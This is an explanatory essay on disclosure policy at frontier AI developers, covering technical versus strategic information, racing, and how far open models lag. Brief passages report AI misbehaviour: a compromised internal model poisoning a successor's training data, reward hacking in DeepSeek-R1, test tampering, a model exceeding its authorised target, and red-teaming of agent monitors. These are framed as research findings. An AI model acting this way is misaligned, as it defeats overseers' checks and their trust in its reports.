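# Deciding What AI Research to Publish: Technical and Strategic Information

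## Technical and strategic information about AI development

Disclosure in AI development means telling people outside an organisation about the AI systems it builds and its plans for them. Each developer has a disclosure policy, written or unwritten, that determines what it reveals, to whom, in what form and when. The choice of policy matters most at frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold is likely to drift away from the real frontier, and the act requires a yearly review of the definition, starting by January 2027.

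### What a developer can disclose

Building a model produces papers, data, source code, weights, test results and plans, and the developer can publish or withhold each of these, wholly or in part. Researchers may describe their method in a paper. They collect and clean data, and write source code for the training run, during which the computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Staff then test the finished model for useful and dangerous abilities, decide who may use it, and plan the next one. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download and run, the model has open weights. If it sells access through a website instead, customers can use the model without having a copy.

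*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power they used, and what happens to a model after release. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test material.

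The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may have come from changes in method, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some of it is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency.

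### Why disclosure might matter for safety

Developers use some of the most capable models internally before the public hears of them, to write code, run experiments and generate training data for later models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the data that trains its successor. Governments and outside researchers cannot judge this risk without knowing what the models can do, what they are used for, and how closely people check their work. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask developers for information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

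They also expect disclosure to improve safety practice inside the companies. Their best example is David Rein of METR, an outside organisation that tests developers' models. Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss, but weaker evidence for publication, because Rein had access that the public did not. Publishing also builds trust, because outsiders can later hold the developer to its statements.

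Charnock and colleagues also see drawbacks to disclosure. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. California's legislators listed competition among the benefits of transparency, but in the AI safety literature it is more often a concern, referred to as "racing".

### Racing, information hazards and the dispute over open AI

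Racing means that competitors give up safety for speed because each fears that another will finish first. Even a team that wants to avoid accidents and would prefer to spend another year on testing may cut that year short if it believes a rival will use the time to overtake it.

What AI research to publish became a public dispute at the end of 2015. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory that would share any patents with the world and whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", including their code. According to the text now on the company's site, its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy of the press release by Brockman and Sutskever (2015) in *OpenAI Announced* ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". The word "safely" matters because critics thought the plan had left out safety.

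Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral would win if the two were evenly matched, but Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. If Dr. Good works out the basic principles and posts them online while he holds off building anything dangerous, Dr. Amoral can use them to build an AI and run it without testing it.

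In the story, Dr. Good has created an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The plans are dangerous because they work. A criminal could misuse a published system, a careless developer could run it untested, or a rival could learn that it is behind and hurry. Only the last of these is racing, and it can happen without a Dr. Amoral, since even two fairly careful teams can race out of fear of each other.

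Bill Hibbard answered Alexander the following March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good without seeing what he was doing. He also expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that it would be hard to develop in secret, and thought governments could find and stop secret projects if the public demanded it. Alexander and Hibbard disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and so about how much time there would be to catch a Dr. Amoral. Alexander feared the release of working designs, whereas much of what Hibbard wanted disclosed was what AI is used for and who is behind it, although he wanted the source code too.

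### Krakovna's distinction

In August 2016, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna addressed the dispute by distinguishing these kinds of information. The title of Krakovna (2016), *Clopen AI*, comes from topology, where a "clopen" set is both closed and open. She was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. She thought that some compromise between complete openness and complete secrecy would be necessary, and that it was possible because developers can judge each aspect of their work separately.

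Krakovna divided information about AI development into two rough categories. Technical information includes research papers, data and source code. Strategic information includes goals, forecasts and timelines, and the composition of ethics boards. Both lists end in "etc.", so they are examples rather than definitions, but they fit a simple rule that technical information helps someone build or reproduce a system, while strategic information shows others where a developer stands and what it intends. By this rule, trained weights are technical and a developer's capabilities are strategic, though Krakovna named neither.

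She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. She also thought a developer could publish part of the code, the objective function that specifies a system's goal, so that the public could check that goal, and withhold the optimisation code that achieves it.

### Bostrom's forms of openness

Krakovna drew on an analysis that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had issued earlier as a technical report. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A laboratory might, for example, publish every paper but no code, or release part of its code a year late. Even the most open laboratories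 of 2016 were far less open than they could have been. As an illustration, Bostrom imagined webcams and microphones that would let outsiders follow research conversations and management meetings.

In the short term he thought almost any increase in openness desirable, mainly because existing techniques would spread faster. His longer-term verdicts, which he set out form by form in the journal version of 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, differ a good deal:

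- **Science and source code:** openness is risky in the late stages, because it could make the race to advanced AI more closely competitive, but it costs less early on.
- **Data:** much the same holds, with the added need to protect users' privacy, though many data sets matter only to one application.
- **Safety techniques:** openness seems "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other forms.
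- **Capabilities and expectations of progress:** the effect is mixed, since society can oversee and adapt to AI better, while in some models the race gets worse.
- **Values, goals and governance:** openness is generally welcome, because it should favour projects with widely attractive goals and may build trust between competitors.

Krakovna summarised Bostrom as holding that strategic openness is likely beneficial in both the short and the long term, and that technical openness is good at first but can become harmful later. This simplifies his view, because he favours sharing safety techniques, which are technical, and is ambivalent about sharing information on capabilities, which is strategic. Classifying information as technical or strategic therefore does not settle whether a developer should publish it.

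On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched a project to help defenders patch the affected systems. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, observes that defenders learn from such a warning that there is something to fix, while competitors learn that somebody has a model good enough to find it. Revealing that capability to competitors is an information hazard even if no code or method is shared.

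Ding concedes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. He has firmer evidence that developers react to this kind of news. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that episode concerned mathematics, and it is not evidence that anyone cut back on safety.

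### Reddel's eleven aspects

Max Reddel's bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (2020), combined the two schemes. Reddel sorted aspects from Bostrom, Krakovna and later work by Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya into Krakovna's two categories, and added development tools himself.

| Category | Aspect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Science | Papers and blog posts, with their theory and algorithms |
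| Technical | Source code | The code base, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and trained models |
| Technical | Data | Data sets and training environments |
| Technical | Safety techniques | Methods for preventing unwanted behaviour, such as a system gaming its reward |
| Technical | Development tools | Software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch |
| Strategic | Capabilities | How well the developer's systems perform |
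| Strategic | Organisational goals | Mission statements, and the aims or existence of particular projects |
| Strategic | Forecasts and timelines | The developer's predictions of its own future capabilities |
| Strategic | Composition of ethics boards | Who the members are |
| Strategic | Timing of release | At once, in stages or never |
| Strategic | Distribution of release | Who receives it, from a single laboratory to the whole public |

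The table lists trained models under source code, although Reddel notes that a research team can publish one without the other. Trained models should now have their own row. In August 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which focuses on weights. It discusses the concern that criminals could use them for hacking, and the reply that criminals will get them anyway while everyone else needs them for defence.

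The last two rows, timing and distribution, differ from the other nine because they describe how a developer releases something. Reddel writes that they apply to any of the technical aspects. His example for timing is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes between February and November 2019, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. Each release gave the public a trained model, which is technical information whatever the date. An announced timetable would count as strategic information because it reveals a plan, but a delay is not in itself information of either kind. It makes more sense to treat date and audience as separate decisions that a developer has to make for each of the other nine aspects.

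## Sorting a result into technical and strategic parts

A single announcement usually contains both kinds of information, so a developer deciding what to publish first has to split its result into separate items. Suppose a laboratory wants to announce that its new model, which it trained with twice the computing power of the last one and a new way of filtering data, solved 80% of a set of programming problems and tampered with the test in 2% of runs. That sentence contains at least four items: the computing power, the filtering, the score and the tampering. The developer can ask two questions about each:

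- What could a rival build or reproduce with this item that it could not before?
- What would a rival or a government learn from it about the developer's position, meaning its resources, its lead and its plans?

The filtering code is technical because a rival could use it directly. Merely mentioning "a new way of filtering data" reveals strategic information, since a rival learns only that the laboratory has improved something. The other items are harder to classify.

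### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it said it would give no further details about the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), dataset construction or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

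The report does not rank these reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did. He told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the company was secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*). Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became capable of more harm. A developer that is secretive for safety can withhold only what is dangerous, but one worried about competitors has a motive to withhold anything useful.

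The table sorts the main contents of the report.

| Item | What OpenAI published | What OpenAI withheld | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer-style model that accepts images and text | Size and other details | Technical |
| Training data | Public and licensed sources, mostly from before September 2021 | How it built the data set | Technical |
| Training method | Predicting the next piece of text, then learning from human ratings of answers | Everything more specific | Technical |
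| Safety techniques | A description of the automated graders that reward proper refusals | Some details of the training | Technical |
| Testing software | The code of OpenAI Evals, a tool for running benchmarks | Nothing stated | Technical |
| Timetable and plans | Six months of safety work before launch, and a commitment to independent audits | Names of future auditors | Strategic |
| Training compute | Ratios between GPT-4 and smaller models | The absolute amount | Mixed |
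| Scaling curves | Plots and the general formula | The engineering that made the results predictable | Mixed |
| Scores | Results on dozens of exams and benchmarks | Nothing stated | Mixed |
| Safety failures | Examples and rates | The most dangerous answers | Mixed |

OpenAI withheld most of what would have helped a rival train GPT-4, except for safety techniques, and published a great deal about how well the model performed. The report explains how OpenAI gave GPT-4 a written rubric, had it classify answers (for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful reply), and used those classifications as rewards in training. Another company could copy this method. OpenAI reported that its safety work as a whole had made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Sharing safety techniques while withholding most other technical details is close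 to Bostrom's position, described above, that safety techniques deserve more openness than other technical work.

Publishing scores also forced OpenAI to reveal a little about its training data. To let readers interpret the results, it had to admit that part of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had got into the data by accident, and that it had deliberately included part of the training set for another, GSM-8K. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI complained, in a post that Kahn quotes, that OpenAI was disclosing "*nothing*" about its training set, which was nearly true.

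### A system card from late 2026

Developers now put much of this information in a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the tests continue past page 70. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that little of the document concerns how the model was made.

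Its successor, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers internal deployment and the model's biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings are strategic information. A government learns from them which models may need attention, and a rival learns that OpenAI thinks its model could substantially help AI research, though neither can use the ratings to build anything.

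The descriptions of training remain general. Anthropic described the data behind its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models of June 2026 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private data sets, and synthetic data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training summary in November's card for version 5.2, and dismissed it in a single sentence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic publishes some information about data elsewhere, such as in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a separate document for its Claude Opus 5 model in the EU. But in the system cards, strategic disclosure has grown a good deal since 2023, while technical disclosure about training has not.

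### How a demonstrated capability helps rivals

Withholding the technical items does not fully protect them, because demonstrating a capability shows rivals that it can be achieved. The announcement often also indicates roughly how.

OpenAI's o1, first released in an early version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024, is a good example. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had improved this reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward strengthens the successful ones. Two plots showed accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, rising with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the reward or the amount of compute.

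OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, apart from a few examples, and showed them a summary written by the model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. OpenAI thought monitoring would work only if it did not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. Developers still had to pay for the hidden text, which the programmer Simon Willison describes as frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

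The competitive reason makes sense because chains of thought can also be used as training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later used its own reasoning model to improve several smaller ones. By this measure, raw reasoning is technical information, even though it looks like ordinary product output.

DeepSeek released that reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. It published the weights and described the method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that it later revised. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, learned as follows:

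1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program checks them. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. Answers also earn a reward for following the required format.
3. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The "advantage" of answer i is A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where r_i is its reward.
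4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only a right answer earns a point, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. The revised paper reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. OpenAI had reported 74.4% for o1.

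This is much more useful to a rival than OpenAI's announcement. Krakovna thought papers were hard to reproduce partly because hyperparameters were difficult to tune. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives many of its hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the number of questions in each training step and the number of steps (10,400).

The dates alone do not prove that DeepSeek learned the method from OpenAI. DeepSeek researchers had published GRPO in 2024, before o1 came out, and chain-of-thought prompting was already well known, so they might have combined the two anyway. But o1 gave every competent laboratory good evidence that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and an expensive training run is easier to justify when someone else's has succeeded. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which removed a possible shortcut, but R1-Zero did not rely on human-written examples of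 reasoning.

OpenAI had already acknowledged this problem in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which said that publicizing a new capability quietly does little to slow competitors when people can easily try it. Small details can also help competitors. David Robusto, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* that rivals might reverse-engineer a company's work from its documentation. He thought this gave companies at least a partial incentive not to keep their documentation up to date.

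### Two nuclear precedents

The US government faced the same problem in August 1945, when it had to decide what to tell the public about the atomic bomb. Its official account, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, appeared six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Smyth worked to a written rule. Information had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to scientists. It also had to pass at least one further test:

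- Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from existing knowledge together with the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
- A small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The Smyth Report described nuclear fission and the main routes to bomb material in general terms. It left out implosion, the method used to compress the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb.

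The part of the rule most relevant to AI is its allowance for what scientists could deduce from the bomb's success. Hiroshima confirmed to outsiders that a bomb was feasible, so there was less point in guarding whatever followed from that. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could gain little after September 2024 by hiding the general idea behind o1, although its code, data and settings were still worth protecting. The comparison is limited because a well-equipped AI company can act on a clue much faster than the Soviet Union could. It needed another four years to test a bomb, even with the help of spies, because it had to produce the uranium and plutonium.

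A halt in publication can also reveal what researchers are working on. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for responses to their discovery and found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain, so his letter was not Moscow's only warning.

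An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject risks the same inference. A routine omission reveals less. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was withholding a range of details, so readers could not tell which mattered most. A training summary that hardly changes from one model to the next, such as Anthropic's, has a similar effect, whatever the company intends.

### Training compute and scaling curves

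Training compute is mainly strategic information. The number of operations used to train a model shows roughly what the developer could afford and whether the model crosses a legal threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations, but nobody could build the model from that number. Training compute becomes partly technical when it appears beside a score. A laboratory that needed ten times as much compute for the same result would learn that a much better method exists, and might look for it.

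Outsiders can also estimate compute with the help of other figures, such as the number of chips or the carbon footprint. Kahn lists both among the facts that OpenAI kept secret about GPT-4. However, OpenAI published some pretraining figures in 2026.

A scaling curve shows how performance changes as compute grows. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. The constant b is negative because loss falls as compute rises, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

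OpenAI hid the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 by setting it to 1 on the plot. If the true amount was K, and x is a model's compute as a fraction of K, then C = Kx and the formula becomes L = (aK^b)x^b + c. Only the first constant changes. A rival therefore cannot recover K from the plot, but could estimate c and the exponent b, which describes how quickly the returns to compute diminish. These estimates would be of limited use, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which other companies do not have.

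The curve still provides both technical and strategic information. The technical information is that the results of an expensive training run can be predicted from cheap experiments, though OpenAI did not explain the infrastructure and optimisation methods that made this possible. The strategic information is that OpenAI could plan a large model with some confidence. Before training finished, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, although the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. The company hoped that developers would routinely register such predictions, because knowing a model's abilities in advance helps with safety decisions.

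### Benchmark scores

A score on its own is strategic, because it tells others how capable a model is. The conditions behind it may be technical. OpenAI reported four results on the 2024 AIME exams:

| Model and procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average result | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per problem | 74% |
| o1, consensus of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

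A rival can learn from the last two rows that generating many answers and choosing among them works, and roughly how much it helps. OpenAI gave even more specific results for a related model that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points when a selection strategy chose which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 if it had submitted them at random.

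Removing those conditions would make the scores less useful to rivals, but also much less useful to everyone else. A government comparing two models needs to know whether one had a thousand attempts. OpenAI stated the number of attempts but withheld the design of its scoring function.

Scores reveal less as models approach the maximum on a test. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A rival learns that Astra has mastered these tests but not how much more it can do. A developer can also publish scores without releasing the model publicly, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with its long system card for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

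### Safety failures

When a developer discovers that its model behaves badly, it can publish how often the behaviour occurs, an example, how to cause it, and how to fix it. The rate is usually strategic information. In the same launch announcement, OpenAI disclosed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test without the usual safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Customers and regulators can use these numbers to judge how far to trust each model. Rivals learn that OpenAI has made progress, but not how.

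An overall judgement of risk is also important for a government to know but of almost no use for building a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

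Examples are harder to sort. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI disclosed that an early GPT-4 had explained how to make a dangerous chemical at home. OpenAI printed the request without the chemical's name and redacted the answer, so readers could see the failure without getting the recipe. In another test, an outside expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and buying chemicals. OpenAI demonstrated this with a leukaemia drug and warned that someone could use the same approach to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Using a harmless drug kept the most sensitive details out of the report, but the report still described the set of tools, which is technical information.

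Information about training failures can be technical too, even when it concerns safety. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural reward models, which are AI models that grade another model's answers, were open to reward hacking. The model being trained learned to earn a high grade without doing the task properly. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to grade reasoning. It used reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Another developer could use this information to avoid both a safety problem and a failed experiment, and there is no obvious way to share the first benefit without the second.

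### Tests for sorting an item

These cases suggest some practical tests that a developer can apply to each item before it publishes anything:

- **Reproduction:** Would the item save a competent team substantial time, assuming the team already knows that the project succeeded? If so, it is technical. The assumption comes from the Smyth rule, and it stops the developer from counting as secret what its announcement will give away anyway.
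- **Reaction:** Would a rival change its budget, schedule or research priorities on learning it, or would a government change its oversight? If so, it is strategic.
- **Combination:** Does the item reveal more beside other published figures than it does alone? Compute and scores should go through this test together.
- **Separation:** Can the developer publish the fact without the method, as OpenAI did when it redacted GPT-4's answer?
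- **Omission:** What would an informed reader conclude if the item were missing, especially if earlier documents had included it?

The first two tests are enough for most items. By these tests, training settings are technical and risk ratings are strategic. Some technical items also have strategic effects. Published weights, for example, let a rival measure exactly how good the model is, but their main effect is to let anyone run it.

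Some items stay in both categories even after the developer has split them as finely as it can. These include a score published with the amount of compute used to achieve it, a scaling curve, the conditions of a benchmark test, and a safety failure described in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The first demonstration of a new capability also belongs in both, because rivals who learn that something is possible also learn what is worth trying. The developer has to estimate the technical and strategic effects of these items separately and weigh them against each other.

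## What publishing a technical result does to the race

Publishing a technical result can speed up the whole field, narrow the gap between the leader and its followers, and make misuse easier. People often confuse these effects because all three give more people access to AI sooner, but publishing a result can have one without the others.

Suppose two teams are looking for the same breakthrough, and at any moment team A is twice as likely as team B to find it. A then has a two-in-three chance of finding it first. If a publication doubles both teams' chances of finding it at any moment, the breakthrough comes sooner but A's chance of winning stays the same. If the publication only helps B catch up with A, A's chance of winning falls to one in two. Whichever team wins, a criminal who could never have found the breakthrough can use it as soon as somebody publishes it.

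### Faster progress for the whole field

Existing techniques spread faster when developers publish them, but over a longer period companies also have to decide whether to pay for new research. Bostrom argues that the long-term effect of openness depends on whether one laboratory chooses to be open or a rule makes everyone open.

If a single laboratory publishes more than is commercially best for it, its competitors can still profit from their own secrets, so they have about as much reason to invest as before. They also get the laboratory's ideas and waste less effort rediscovering them. Bostrom thinks this probably speeds up progress, especially if the laboratory publishes theory or better processes rather than a product that competes with commercial ones. He assumes that the laboratory would not have spent the lost profits on research. Even then, there may be exceptions. In a growth model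 by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free innovation under some conditions displaces so much commercial innovation that growth falls.

A law or a strong professional norm that made every developer share would also reduce what each could earn from its discoveries. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter expect companies to invest less when they cannot hold even a temporary monopoly on their ideas. On the other hand, companies would save the cost of duplicated research and of negotiating over one another's patents, and they would keep some reasons to invest:

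- Doing original research keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's.
- Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even without secrecy.
- An inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that develops a new way to extract ore and profits from its own deposits, even though its rivals can copy the technique.
- Researchers like to publish, so an open employer can hire better ones.

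Bostrom concludes that a general rule of openness could speed up or slow down progress, depending on the context and the kind of openness. The mining example seems the most relevant to frontier developers. A company with a lot of computing power can profit more from a published training method than a company with little, so it would still have some reason to look for new methods.

He did not expect small changes in openness to alter the speed of AI development much. If more openness did speed it up, the world would have less time to prepare. He thought safety researchers would share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help safety research less than other AI research, and safety could fall behind. Faster progress also has benefits, especially for people alive today. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, and advanced AI might lower that rate or prevent some other catastrophe.

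### A smaller gap between leader and followers

Bostrom gave more weight to the gap between the leading developer and the others. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the frontier when one of them is about to build a very advanced system. The leader then loses two options that it might need for safety.

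One use of a lead is to pause for safety work. Some safety measures may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can complete them in advance. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes another six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would probably have to give up first place.

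The other is to accept a worse product. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its developer might have to restrict what it can do. A leader with a large advantage could accept these limitations for a while and use the time to find a better safety method or negotiate limits with other developers. In a close race, a competitor without these limitations would overtake the leader.

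A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to slow down.

### The key-ideas model

The same arithmetic appears in a small model that Bostrom put in a footnote. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a constant rate r. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability

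p = 1 − e^(−ry)

If n researchers work together and share what they find, their probability of having it is

q = 1 − e^(−rny) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a result requires k independent ideas, and a lone researcher finds each with probability p, while a group that shares its ideas finds each with probability q. The lone researcher then finds all k with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If p is 0.1 for each member of a group of ten, q is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

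| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |
| 2 | 1% | 42% | 42 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 28% | 276 times |

If a result requires only one idea, a group of ten researchers is less than ten times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher, because several of them may find the same idea. If it requires three ideas, the group is far more than ten times as likely to succeed, because the lone researcher has to find all three.

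If an AI needs three ideas and other people publish two of them, everyone moves from the bottom row to the top. The lone researcher's chance rises by a factor of 100, from 0.1% to 10%, while the group's rises by a factor of only about 2.4, from 28% to 65%. The group's chance was 276 times the lone researcher's, and it is now 6.5 times. If somebody publishes the third idea too, the group has no advantage in ideas.

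The model also shows how sharing affects speed. If the ten researchers work in secret from one another, the chance that at least one finds all three ideas is about 1%, compared with 28% if they share. If there is only one idea to find, their chance is 65% either way. So in this model, sharing speeds up the field most when success requires many separate ideas, which is also when secrecy gives a large group its greatest advantage.

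Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. Its main omission is computing power, so in the model anyone who has all the ideas can immediately build the AI. If computers were so plentiful that only a last insight was missing, openness would make a small group more likely to build the AI first. If computing power were the bottleneck, openness would favour whoever had the most of it, such as large companies and governments.

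Recent evidence suggests that computing power is the main constraint at the frontier. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It considers whether companies with much smaller computing budgets could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models (loosely called distillation).

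Copying can be fast even when the leader publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months. But Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would move on in that time. The leader can copy the follower too, particularly if the follower publishes. Distillation seems to help followers more than copying methods does, and might let them match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power.

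### How long a lead lasts

The best available measurements of the gap compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. On a given date, the measured gap is the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open model.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, and first used it to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in October 2025. When Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026, it counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model's score was not significantly higher. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was two months longer. In December, Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and measured the lag in days.

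Others have measured hacking ability separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI published the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry published a comparison for Epoch AI in October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

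| Source | Ability and period | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | General, 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or 177 for the best US open model |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
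| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. The general lag that Epoch AI measured grew slightly between its two studies, while the cybersecurity lag that AISI measured shrank. The result also depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows every day until the next open release. The best open model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

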